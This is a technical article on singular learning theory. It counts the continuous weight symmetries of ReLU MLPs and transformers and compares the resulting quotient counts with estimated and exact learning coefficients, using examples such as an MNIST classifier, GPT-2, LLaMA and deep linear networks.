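# How much of the low learning coefficient of trained networks do weight symmetries explain?

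## Parameter counts, weight symmetries and the learning coefficient

A neural network computes a function that depends on many adjustable parameters, its weights and biases. Training changes them step by step until the loss, a measure of error, is low. The number of parameters, d, is a poor measure of a trained network's complexity, because many different parameter settings produce the same function, or very nearly the same loss. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe has developed since about 2001, instead uses the learning coefficient, λ. It works as an effective number of parameters, scaled so that λ = d/2 for a model with no redundancy.

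Some of a network's redundancy comes from weight symmetries, which are continuous changes of the weights that leave the network's function the same on every input. These symmetries follow from the architecture, so one can count them without training the network. Each independent symmetry lowers the maximum possible λ by 1/2. It is much less clear how far they explain the values of λ that researchers report.

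In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 1,863,690 parameters and used sampling to estimate its learning coefficient λ at about 1,000. Half the parameter count is 931,845. The network has two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, and each of these neurons brings one symmetry. Subtracting these 2,048 symmetries from the parameter count before halving it gives 930,821, which is still about 930 times the estimate.

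### Volume scaling

The definition of λ starts from a set of weights w\* at a local minimum of the population loss L, which is the average loss over the whole data distribution and not just over a training set. Take a small ball around w\* in which no point has a lower loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in that ball whose loss exceeds L(w\*) by less than a tolerance ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume follows a law of the form

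$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

where c is a positive constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive integer. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) at w\*. The global learning coefficient is the smallest LLC among the global minima.

Lau and colleagues illustrate the law with two losses in two weights. For L = w₁² + w₂², the weights within tolerance form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. For L = w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, and the weights within tolerance form a cross. Integrating over the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1 gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ shrinks the disc's area by a factor of ten thousand, but the cross's area by a factor of only about ten, from 0.76 to 0.08.

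In both examples m = 1. For the loss w₁²w₂², the region of the same square where the loss is below ε has area 4√ε(1 − ½ log ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The extra logarithm changes the volume much less than the power of ε does, so a comparison between λ and the parameter count can ignore it.

The curvature at a minimum does not determine λ. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is zero at the origin for both w₁²w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂², although they have different λ. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) use a similar comparison in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* to argue against complexity measures based on the flatness of the minimum. Half the rank of the Hessian is still a lower bound on λ.

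Under the volume law, each halving of ε shrinks the low-loss region, so picking it out within the ball takes about λ more bits. For the digit classifier, that is roughly 1,000 more bits per halving if the estimate is right, and 930,821 if symmetries are the only redundancy.

λ also governs how a Bayesian learner behaves as the number of examples n grows. Such a learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights and updates it on the data. Its free energy in the neighbourhood of w\* is minus the logarithm of the probability that those weights, averaged under the prior, give to the data. For large n this expands as

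$$F_n = n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1)$$

where L_n is the loss on the n examples and the last term stays bounded in probability. A region with lower free energy holds more of the learner's belief, so a solution with slightly higher loss can win against a more accurate one if its λ is low enough. The leading term of the Bayesian generalisation error, the expected excess loss on new data, is λ/n.

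A sender who shares an architecture with a receiver can first transmit a description of a fitted model and then the data, encoded with that model. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that some code of this type exceeds the ideal length by λ log n to leading order, provided that the architecture can represent the true distribution exactly.

These formulas hold in the limit of large n. The digit classifier was trained on 60,000 images, so with λ = 1,000 the ratio λ/n is about 0.017 nats per image (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With λ = 930,821 it is about 15.5 nats, whereas guessing uniformly among the ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3 nats. If λ were 930,821, 60,000 images would be far too few for the formulas to apply.

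### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different predicted distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix describes how fast the predicted distribution changes as the weights move in each direction. A model that fails either condition is singular. Textbook linear regression is regular, while neural networks are singular.

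Near the minimum of a regular model, the loss rises quadratically in all d directions. The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid with d axes, each proportional to √ε, so the volume scales as ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. The curvature affects the constant c but not the exponent. λ is also the same for every data distribution, unlike in singular models.

In a singular model, λ is at most d/2. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so a smooth loss rises at most quadratically near it, and the region where the loss is within ε of the minimum contains a ball with radius proportional to √ε. The region's volume therefore shrinks no faster than ε^(d/2). Directions in which the loss is flat or rises more slowly than a quadratic add volume and can lower the exponent λ.

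### How a symmetry lowers the ceiling

Most of the symmetries in the digit classifier come from its activation function, the ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A hidden neuron with incoming weights u, bias b and outgoing weights v contributes v·ReLU(u·x + b) to the next layer. If we multiply u and b by any positive number α and divide v by α, this contribution stays the same, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). As α varies, the weights trace a curve along which the network's function is constant.

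All the settings that the symmetries can turn given weights into form an orbit. Its dimension, g, is the number of independent directions in which the symmetries move those weights. If each hidden neuron has one rescaling symmetry and no neuron's weights are all zero, g is at least the number of hidden neurons.

The loss cannot change along an orbit, and that limits λ. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, states the general theorem, which is due to Watanabe: if the loss stays at its minimum while some of the coordinates vary freely, λ is at most half the number of coordinates that remain. Near weights with an orbit of dimension g, one can choose coordinates so that g of them run along the orbit. The choice is harmless, because Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth and invertible change of coordinates does not alter λ. Hence

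$$\lambda \le \frac{d-g}{2}$$

The mathematician Daniel Murfet gives a simple example in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. A loss in ten variables that is a sum of eight squares has two free directions, and its λ is 8/2. The bound is exact in this case because the loss is quadratic in the remaining eight directions.

Watanabe's theorems assume that the model is an analytic function of its weights. ReLU networks can violate this assumption because the ReLU function has a kink, but Lau and colleagues still apply the definition to them.

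Discrete symmetries do not count towards g. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with their weights, leaves the function unchanged, as does flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights if its activation is an odd function such as tanh. Each of these operations takes the weights to a distant copy, or occasionally leaves them where they are, so it adds no direction in which they can move continuously. However many copies there are, they only multiply the total volume by a constant, which does not affect the exponent. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives an example in which three separate orbits produce the same function. With d − g = 8 in that network, λ is 4, the same as it would be with a single orbit.

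### Symmetry and degeneracy

If weight symmetries were the only redundancy, λ would be (d − g)/2. We call this value the quotient count, because d − g is the number of dimensions left after dividing out the symmetries. The residual degeneracy is the quotient count minus the true LLC. It is never negative, and it is zero when the loss rises quadratically in all d − g remaining directions.

Degeneracy is broader than weight symmetry and covers any way in which the loss fails to rise quadratically as the weights move away from the minimum. A weight symmetry holds for all inputs and throughout weight space, while other degeneracies may exist only at particular weights or only on particular data. In the AXRP interview, Murfet calls symmetries such as rescaling "boring generic symmetries". He says they are enough to prove that a network is singular, but he is interested in the different kinds of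 degeneracy that different solutions have.

A network with two weights is enough to separate the two notions. Let a single hidden neuron square its input, so that the network computes b(ax)² = ba²x². Multiplying a by α and dividing b by α² is a symmetry. Suppose the correct function is tx² for some number t. The squared error is then proportional to (ba² − t)², and for t = 0 this is b²a⁴, the second of the two losses above. Graziani gives λ = 1/2 for every nonzero t and 1/4 for t = 0. Applying the volume law at individual minima fills in the rest:

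| Correct t | Weights (b, a) | Orbit dimension g | Quotient count | LLC | Residual degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any minimum | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The architecture and its symmetry are the same in every row. When t = 0, all three weight settings also compute the same function, yet the LLC at (1, 0) is half that at (0, 1), because the loss rises as the fourth power of a at one point and as the square of b at the other. At (0, 0), rescaling leaves the weights unchanged, so the orbit has dimension zero and the quotient count goes up while the LLC stays low. g therefore depends on the particular weights as well as the architecture.

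In a large network, one local degeneracy can lower the ceiling on λ more than many symmetries combined. If all outgoing weights of one neuron in the digit classifier's first hidden layer are zero, its 784 incoming weights and its bias can take any values without affecting the output. Rescaling would have supplied one of these 785 free directions. The other 784 lower the ceiling on λ by a further 392, as much as 784 additional rescaling symmetries would. Data can have a similar effect. If one pixel is black in every image that the data distribution can produce, the 1,024 weights leading from it are free on that distribution, though they would affect the output for an image in which that pixel is bright. Neither case is a weight symmetry, and both belong to the residual.

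For one family of networks, theorems establish exactly when a residual exists. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose activation raises its input to a fixed power r. It shows that when r is large enough, the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the computed function with respect to the weights, has rank d − g unless some neuron is inactive or redundant. A neuron is inactive if all its incoming or all its outgoing weights are zero, and redundant if its incoming weights are proportional to those of another neuron in its layer. Graziani shows that λ therefore equals the quotient count if weights with an inactive or redundant neuron cannot produce the true function or approach it arbitrarily closely. For polynomial networks more generally, Graziani also shows that when every neuron is in use and the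 Jacobian has rank ρ below d − g, λ is at most (d − g + ρ)/4, which is less than the quotient count.

These results give the quotient count a firm meaning as a baseline, but they do not apply to practical networks. They require the power r to exceed 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1), where D is the largest width after the input and L is the number of weight matrices. For a network with the digit classifier's dimensions, this threshold is about ten trillion. A ReLU network trained on images has no comparable guarantee, so its residual has to be measured or derived from an argument specific to its weights and data.

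The residual degeneracy is defined using the true LLC, but sampling gives only an estimate, λ̂. The difference between the quotient count and λ̂ is therefore the residual degeneracy plus any estimation error. For the digit classifier this difference is about 929,800, and we can't attribute all of it to the network without first checking how accurate λ̂ is.

Published comparisons often set an estimate of λ directly beside the parameter count d. Lau and colleagues, for instance, describe 1,000 as a tiny percentage of the total number of weights. Since a network with no redundancy has λ = d/2, this comparison introduces a factor of two unrelated to degeneracy. A sound comparison keeps both sides in units of λ, comparing estimates with (d − g)/2 and measuring the effect of symmetries as g/2. The rescaling symmetries of the digit classifier then account for 1,024 of the difference of roughly 930,800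 between d/2 and the estimate, or about 0.1%.

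## Counting the symmetry dimensions of an MLP and a transformer

To compute the quotient count (d − g)/2 for a network, we need its orbit dimension g. We find g by looking through the architecture for places where one set of weights feeds into another. If we can transform the first set and undo the transformation in the second without changing the network's output on any input, each free parameter of the transformation adds one to g. The number of free parameters depends on what lies between the two sets. If nothing lies between them, the transformation can be any invertible matrix. A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately usually allows either one scale factor per neuron or no free parameters.

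### Feed-forward layers

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of fully connected layers with an activation function after each hidden layer. If there were no activation, we could multiply the first layer's weights and biases by any invertible h × h matrix, where h is the number of hidden neurons, and the next layer's weights by its inverse without changing the network's output. These matrices form the general linear group GL(h), which has h² dimensions.

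Activation functions remove most of this freedom. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the symmetries that remain for common activation functions. ReLU and LeakyReLU keep one positive rescaling per neuron, so the contribution to g falls from h² to h. Tanh keeps only sign flips, which are discrete and add nothing to g. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU used in GPT-2, generally adds nothing either, because GELU(αz) equals α·GELU(z) for every z only when α = 1.

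Gated layers fall in between. In a SwiGLU layer, the type that Llama models use, each hidden unit computes two linear functions of the input, the gate and the "up projection", and multiplies them after passing the gate through a nonlinearity. A "down projection" then maps the products to the layer's output. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that one can scale a unit's up weights by c and its down weights by 1/c while leaving the gate alone, which gives one symmetry dimension per unit.

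An MLP's output is HW, where H is the matrix of hidden activations and W is the down weights. For any rotation R, HW = (HR)(RᵀW), but this identity isn't a weight symmetry. H comes out of a nonlinearity, so no earlier weights can absorb R. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses symmetries to make language models easier to compress, notes this limit.

The digit classifier's g of 2,048 counts only the rescalings in its two ReLU layers and leaves out a redundancy in the output layer. The classifier turns ten scores, the logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, whose output doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit. We can therefore add the same vector to all ten rows of the last weight matrix, and the same number to all ten biases, without changing the predicted probabilities. That gives 1,025 more directions. They change the logits, so they count as symmetries only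 if "the network's function" means its probabilities, but the loss stays the same either way. Including them would lower the quotient count to 930,308.5, a change of less than 0.06%, and we keep 930,821 as the baseline.

### Attention heads

A transformer represents each token as a vector of d_model numbers, called the residual stream, which successive layers read and add to. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each consists of several heads. From each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are shorter vectors of length d_h. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how strongly the first attends to the second. The head averages the values using these attention weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream.

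The dot products depend on the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K only through their product. For any invertible d_h × d_h matrix S, we can replace W_Q by SW_Q and W_K by S⁻ᵀW_K (the inverse transpose of S, times W_K), because

$$(S^{-\top}W_K)^{\top}(S\,W_Q) = W_K^{\top}S^{-1}S\,W_Q = W_K^{\top}W_Q$$

If the head has query and key biases, they transform along with the weights. The matrix S has d_h² free entries, so this symmetry contributes d_h² to g. The value and output matrices are also multiplied together with no nonlinearity between them, which contributes another d_h². Each head therefore adds 2d_h².

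*Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) derives the same number another way. The product W_KᵀW_Q is a d_model × d_model matrix of rank at most d_h. Its singular value decomposition consists of two sets of d_h orthonormal vectors and d_h singular values. Subtracting the orthonormality constraints leaves 2·d_model·d_h − d_h² free numbers. The two weight matrices hold 2·d_model·d_h numbers, so d_h² of them are redundant. In the usual design with H heads, d_h = d_model/H, so the symmetries make up a fraction 1/(2H) of a layer's attention weights, or about 4% with 12 heads.

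Some papers count fewer dimensions. In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, François and Ravera (2026) allow GL(d_h) for the values and outputs but only the orthogonal group O(d_h), the rotations and reflections, for queries and keys. They argue that a general linear change preserves the dot product only if the metric changes to compensate. But this is true only if the same matrix must act on the queries and the keys. The architecture doesn't require that, and the inverse transpose in the formula above supplies the compensation. For d_h = 128, the restriction would give 8,128 dimensions instead of the full group's 16,384. *GaugeQuant* counts only rotations, because those are what its compression method needs. Every flat direction matters for the learning coefficient, so the larger group is the right one to count.

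### The residual stream and van Nierop's formula

We can also rotate the residual stream, as long as we also rotate everything that writes to it or reads from it, including the token embeddings and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vectors into logits. Each layer adds its output to what is already in the stream, so we can choose only one rotation for the whole network rather than one per layer.

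A normalisation step comes between writing and reading here. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the d_model components and divides by their standard deviation. The rotations that leave the all-ones vector in place commute with this step and form the group SO(d_model − 1), which has (d_model − 1)(d_model − 2)/2 dimensions. RMSNorm skips the mean subtraction, so it commutes with all of SO(d_model).

François and Ravera caution that LayerNorm, biases and elementwise nonlinearities prevent a full transformer block from being invariant under arbitrary changes of basis in the residual stream. Of these, only LayerNorm limits which symmetries can be counted. Biases can rotate along with the weights that write to the stream, and the MLP's nonlinearity acts in the hidden layer, after the input weights have undone the rotation.

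Adding the heads and the rotation together gives the formula of van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*:

$$g = 2\,n_{\text{layers}}\,n_{\text{heads}}\,d_h^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{model}}-1)(d_{\text{model}}-2)$$

He evaluates it for three models. The totals and shares below are his, but we calculated the split into two terms from the models' published dimensions.

| Model | Layers × heads | d_h | d_model | Heads | Rotation | Total g | Share of parameters |
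|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 × 12 | 64 | 768 | 1,179,648 | 293,761 | 1,473,409 | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 × 25 | 64 | 1,600 | 9.8 million | 1.3 million | 11.1 million | 0.7% |
| LLaMA 65B | 80 × 64 | 128 | 8,192 | 168 million | 34 million | 201 million | 0.3% |

The share falls in larger models mainly because they have more heads. Each head's symmetries depend on d_h, which stays at 64 or 128 as the models get wider.

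### What shrinks the count

Van Nierop's derivation assumes a plain dot product between queries and keys, LayerNorm, and input and output embeddings that one can rotate independently. None of the three models meets all these assumptions.

Most recent language models, including LLaMA, use rotary position encoding. It divides each query and key into d_h/2 pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different frequency for each pair. This inserts a rotation R between W_Q and W_K that depends on how far apart the two tokens are, and S must commute with R for every distance. S can therefore only rotate and scale each pair. This leaves two free numbers per pair, or d_h per head, so for d_h = 128 the query-key symmetry shrinks from 16,384 dimensions to 128. *GaugeQuant* counts half as many because it leaves out the scalings, which Kim confirms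 are still symmetries under rotary encoding. Rotary encoding does not affect the value-output symmetry.

Grouped-query attention reduces the count further. Several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so they have to transform together, and the symmetries belong to groups of heads. In Morrow's example, Llama-2-70B has 64 heads in 8 groups with d_h = 128, and grouping alone reduces the query-key dimensions of each layer from 1,048,576 to 131,072. The model also uses rotary encoding, and by Morrow's rule for the combination only 8 × 128 = 1,024 remain. We calculate that all the heads in the model's 80 layers then contribute about 10.6 million dimensions, roughly a third of the 33.6 million from rotating the residual stream.

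Tied embeddings can break the rotation symmetry. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, and its final LayerNorm multiplies each component by a learned gain. Let e be a token's row in that matrix, x the normalised final vector and D the diagonal matrix of gains. The token's logit is then eᵀDx, apart from a bias term. Rotating the residual stream by R rotates both e and x, so the logit becomes eᵀRᵀDRx. The logits stay the same only if RᵀDR = D. Every rotation satisfies this if all the gains are equal, but no continuous family of rotations does if they all differ. Changing the gains to compensate doesn't help, because D has to remain diagonal. A model with a separate unembedding matrix avoids this problem because that matrix can be adjusted to keep the logits the same.

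Training is unlikely to make GPT-2's gains exactly equal, so its count should exclude the rotation's 293,761 dimensions. That leaves 1,179,648 dimensions, or 1.0% of the parameters instead of 1.3%. GPT-2 does satisfy the assumption that attention heads use a plain dot product, because it adds position vectors to the token embeddings before the first layer and leaves the heads unchanged.

LLaMA 65B keeps its rotation symmetry because its embeddings are separate, and it gains 8,191 dimensions because it uses RMSNorm. However, rotary encoding reduces the query-key part of the attention heads' symmetry from 84 million dimensions to 0.66 million. The feed-forward layers add 1.8 million, because SwiGLU, like ReLU, keeps its rescaling symmetries. Van Nierop concludes that the nonlinearity rules out any symmetry in these layers, which is true of GELU but not of ReLU or SwiGLU. Our corrected total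 is about 120 million dimensions, or 0.18% of the parameters, compared with his 201 million, or 0.3%.

### Small redundancies, and a two-layer transformer

Researchers have estimated the learning coefficients of small language models, including a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. It has 3,355,016 parameters, a width of 256 and eight heads per layer, so d_h = 32. The heads contribute 2 × 2 × 8 × 32² = 32,768 symmetry dimensions, and the rotation contributes 255 × 254/2 = 32,385. This gives g = 65,153, about 1.9% of the parameters, and a quotient count of 1,644,931.5.

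Van Nierop's formula omits several smaller redundancies, which we can list for a model of this size. We get exactly the right parameter total if we assume a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, 1,024 positions, separate embedding and unembedding matrices, biases throughout, and a LayerNorm before each attention layer and before the output. For that layout, we count the following redundancies.

| Redundancy | Directions |
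|---|---|
| Gains of the three LayerNorms | 768 |
| Biases of the three LayerNorms | 768 |
| Key biases | 512 |
| Value biases | 512 |
| A constant added to all logits | 257 |
| A vector moved from the token embeddings to the position embeddings | 256 |
| Directions that mean subtraction removes | 13,074 |

The matrices applied to a LayerNorm's output can absorb its gains, and the biases added after them can absorb its biases. Morrow proves the two results about attention biases. A key bias adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Because the attention weights sum to one, a value bias passes through the weighted average unchanged and then merges with the output bias. The proof for key biases assumes no rotary encoding, which would make the bias's contribution to each score vary with the key's position.

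The last row is by far the largest. Because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, we can add the same number to all 256 components of any token or position embedding without changing the network's output. The same applies to everything the attention layers add to the residual stream. The normalised vector always has mean zero, so adding a constant to every entry in a row of any matrix that multiplies it also has no effect.

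After we remove two overlaps, the entries in the table add 16,145 to g. This is a quarter of the main count, but it lowers the quotient count by only 0.5%, to about 1.637 million. We use g = 65,153 for this model and treat it as slightly low.

### Pythia-6.9B

Pythia-6.9B is an openly available language model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a width of 4,096 and d_h = 128. It uses LayerNorm, GELU and separate embedding matrices, so the rotation is still a symmetry and the MLPs have no rescaling symmetries. It applies rotary encoding to 32 of the 128 components of each head.

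The query-key symmetry of such a head has 32 dimensions from the 32 rotary components and 96² = 9,216 from the other 96, which still allow any invertible matrix. A matrix that mixed the two sets of components would not commute with the rotations. The values and outputs add 16,384 dimensions, for a total of 25,632 per head. The 1,024 heads contribute 26.2 million dimensions and the residual rotation contributes 8.4 million, so g is about 34.6 million, or 0.5% of the 6.86 billion parameters. The quotient count is about 3.41 billion.

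The result doesn't depend much on the rotary share. If rotary encoding covered every component, g would be 25.3 million, or 0.4% of the parameters. If it covered none, g would be 41.9 million, or 0.6%. The small redundancies would add two to three million.

### Completeness

All these counts include only known symmetries. If they miss any symmetry dimensions, g is too low, and the quotient count is too high by 1/2 for each one missed. A set of symmetries is complete if any two weight settings that compute the same function are related by one of them.

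In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) restate a theorem about single attention layers without rotary encoding, which they credit to Tran and colleagues (2025). It applies to two layers that compute the same function, provided that all their query, key, value and output matrices have full rank d_h and no two heads within a layer have the same query-key product. Two such layers have the same number of heads, and one can be turned into the other by reordering heads and applying the two GL(d_h) symmetries to each head. The theorem still holds when sinusoidal position vectors are added to the input, because they only shift it.

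The new theorem of 2026 covers rotary encoding, where the smaller query-key group, with d_h dimensions per head, again contains all the query-key symmetries. To prove this, Tran and colleagues take two attention layers that compute the same function and subtract one from the other, which gives a larger attention layer whose output is always zero. Multiplying out the softmax denominators gives a sum of exponentials with polynomial coefficients, and this sum is zero for every input. They show that heads with different score matrices are linearly independent in such a sum, so the heads of the two layers have to cancel in matching pairs.

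Randomly drawn weights satisfy the conditions of both theorems with probability one. Training doesn't draw weights at random, so a particular trained network could still violate them.

The theorems also cover only one layer. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) combines the attention group with permutations of the MLP's neurons, notes that ReLU scaling and layer normalisation add further symmetries, and leaves the complete group of a transformer block to future work. Two years later, Tran and colleagues knew of no complete characterisation of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. The values of g for whole transformers are therefore lower bounds.

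The symmetries of an MLP depend on its activation. Zhao and colleagues report that for tanh networks, under known conditions, reorderings and sign flips are the only symmetries. Both are discrete, so generic tanh networks have g = 0. ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. When no layer is wider than the one before it, or when all layers are wider than the input, some region of weight space with positive volume has no hidden symmetries. Both hidden layers of the digit classifier are wider than its 784 inputs, so it seems to meet the second condition. But that region may be a small part of weight space, and the result doesn't establish whether training ends inside it. Zhao and colleagues also cite experiments in which hidden symmetries become rarer as networks get wider and more common as they get deeper.

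### Group dimension and orbit dimension

A count can also come out too high. The usual mistake is to subtract the dimension of the symmetry group when one should subtract the dimension of the orbit. The two agree if every small transformation in the group actually moves the weights. If some of them leave the weights where they are, those transformations form a subgroup, the stabiliser, and

$$g = \dim(\text{group}) - \dim(\text{stabiliser})$$

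The difference is extreme in an example Morrow uses to introduce redundancy in general. Each token is a single number, so a head's query and key matrices are just two columns of d_h numbers each. Only the dot product of the columns matters, so 2d_h − 1 of the 2d_h parameters are redundant. For d_h = 64, that is 127 out of 128. The group GL(64) has 4,096 dimensions, and subtracting those from 128 parameters would give a negative number. Most of those dimensions affect only directions that neither column occupies, so they don't change the parameters.

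The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a head's matrices lose rank. If W_Q has rank r_Q and W_K has rank r_K, the stabiliser has (d_h − r_Q)(d_h − r_K) dimensions, and the query-key part of g is

$$d_h^2 - (d_h - r_Q)(d_h - r_K)$$

With r_Q = r_K = 1, this gives the 2d_h − 1 of Morrow's example. In a head with d_h = 64 where both matrices have rank 48, the orbit has 3,840 dimensions instead of 4,096, so the quotient count is 128 higher than it would be if calculated from the group's dimension. If either matrix has full rank, the correction is zero.

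Morrow's training runs offer some evidence that it usually does. He trained a small character-level transformer with d_h = 64 on Shakespeare for 5,000 steps, using different optimisers, and tracked the smallest eigenvalues of W_QW_Qᵀ and W_KW_Kᵀ. Their sum reaches zero only if both matrices lose rank, which did not happen in any run. The models were small, and this test would not detect weights that are merely close to losing rank.

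For any particular network, one can avoid the mistake by counting the linearly independent directions in which the symmetries move its weights. A symmetry that leaves the weights unchanged then adds nothing to the count, and two symmetries that move them in the same direction count once.

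## Models whose learning coefficient is known exactly

The quotient count is an upper bound on λ. For most trained networks, we can only estimate how far λ falls below it. For a few families of simpler networks, mathematicians have derived λ exactly, so we can calculate the residual degeneracy without sampling.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has no activation functions. It multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, so a single matrix could compute the same linear map. We can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between two neighbouring weight matrices without changing this map, so the network has many symmetries.

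Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the λ of these networks in 2024, which Lau and colleagues restate. It assumes a squared-error loss and a network that can represent the true map exactly. Let the layers, from input to output, have widths H₀, H₁, …, H_L, and let r be the rank of the true map, which is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. Layer j then has a surplus width Δ_j = H_j − r. Only the narrowest layers matter. The formula selects ℓ + 1 of them so that, if S is the sum of their surplus widths, no selected layer has a surplus above S/ℓ and every other layer does. With i and j running over the selected layers,

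$$\lambda = \frac{r(H_0+H_L)-r^2}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i<j}\Delta_i\Delta_j - \frac{(\ell-1)\,S^2}{4\ell} + \frac{a(\ell-a)}{4\ell}$$

The first term is half the number of free parameters in the true map, since a matrix of rank r with H_L rows and H₀ columns has r(H₀ + H_L) − r² of them. The next two terms depend only on the surplus widths, so they give the amount that unused capacity adds to λ. The last term, where a is the remainder from dividing S by ℓ, is at most ℓ/16.

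If all layers have the same width h, the formula selects every layer, ℓ is the number of weight matrices, and the expression simplifies to

$$\lambda = \frac{2hr-r^2}{2} + \frac{(h-r)^2(\ell+1)}{4\ell} + \frac{a(\ell-a)}{4\ell}$$

Such a network has ℓh² weights. There are ℓ − 1 places to insert an invertible matrix, and each adds at most h² to the orbit dimension, so the quotient count is at least h²/2, which is 5,000 for h = 100. We calculate the following values for h = 100.

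| Weight matrices ℓ | Rank r | Half the parameters | Lowest quotient count | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,687.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,987.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,750 |
| 10 | 0 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 2,750 |
| 100 | 0 | 500,000 | 5,000 | 2,525 |

When the true map has full rank, λ equals the quotient count, so symmetries fully explain its low value. Otherwise λ is lower than the quotient count by (h − r)²(ℓ − 1)/(4ℓ), apart from the small last term. This shortfall grows with the square of the unused rank, h − r. With a quotient count of 5,000, for example, it is 312.5 for a map of rank 50 and 1,012.5 for a map of rank 10.

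Depth lowers λ further. For r = 0, the main term tends to 2,500 as we add matrices, but the remainder term keeps λ slightly higher. λ reaches 2,525 with 100 matrices and stays there as more are added. In networks of equal width, low rank can therefore bring λ no lower than half the quotient count, however deep the network is.

For the linear network in the last row of the table, λ is 497,475 below half the parameter count, and symmetries account for 495,000 of that gap, or 99.5%. For the digit classifier, they account for about 0.1% of the gap between half the parameter count and the estimated λ. The classifier's ReLUs rule out most of the symmetries that a linear network has.

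Lau and colleagues also evaluated the formula for randomly drawn networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and widths between 100 and 2,000. λ decreased with depth, even though the deeper networks had more parameters.

The rank of the map a network computes can also change during training. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, trained linear networks from very small initial weights. Such networks pass close to a series of saddle points, and the rank of the map they compute increases from one to the next. Each time a network moved to the next saddle, its training loss dropped and its estimated LLC rose. Aoyagi's formula doesn't apply directly to saddle points, because they are not minima, but it also gives a higher learning coefficient when the rank r is higher.

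### Different minima of the same loss

Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, which is the smallest LLC among the global minima. A training run ends near one minimum, whose LLC may be higher.

In a two-layer linear network with 100 × 100 weight matrices and a true map of zero, the global minima are all pairs with W₂W₁ = 0. At one minimum, W₂ = 0 and W₁ is invertible. Near it, the product is zero only if all 10,000 entries of W₂ are zero, and the loss rises quadratically in each of them, so the LLC is half of that number, 5,000. At another minimum, both matrices have rank 50 and W₂ maps every output of W₁ to zero. We calculate an LLC of 3,750 there, which is the global value.

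| Rank of W₁ | Rank of W₂ | Orbit dimension g | Quotient count | LLC | Residual degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 75 | 25 | 8,125 | 5,937.5 | 4,062.5 | 1,875 |
| 50 | 50 | 7,500 | 6,250 | 3,750 | 2,500 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 3,750 | 6,250 |

When both matrices have rank 50, we can move the weights in 12,500 independent directions and keep the product at zero. The symmetries account for 7,500 of these. The other 5,000 come from changes such as multiplying W₁ on the right by an invertible matrix, which mixes the network's inputs. Mixing the inputs has no effect on a map that is zero, though it would normally change a nonzero one. These 5,000 directions are residual degeneracy, and they lower λ by 2,500.

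In the last row, every weight is zero. The symmetries can't move these weights, so the quotient count is the full d/2. The LLC is still 3,750, the lowest value it takes anywhere. It can't be higher because every ball around the origin contains scaled-down copies of the pairs of rank 50.

The residual therefore depends on which quotient count we subtract λ from. The earlier residual of 1,250 used a count of 5,000, the lowest that any minimum can have. The minima that attain λ = 3,750 have smaller orbits and therefore higher counts, so the residual there is at least 2,500.

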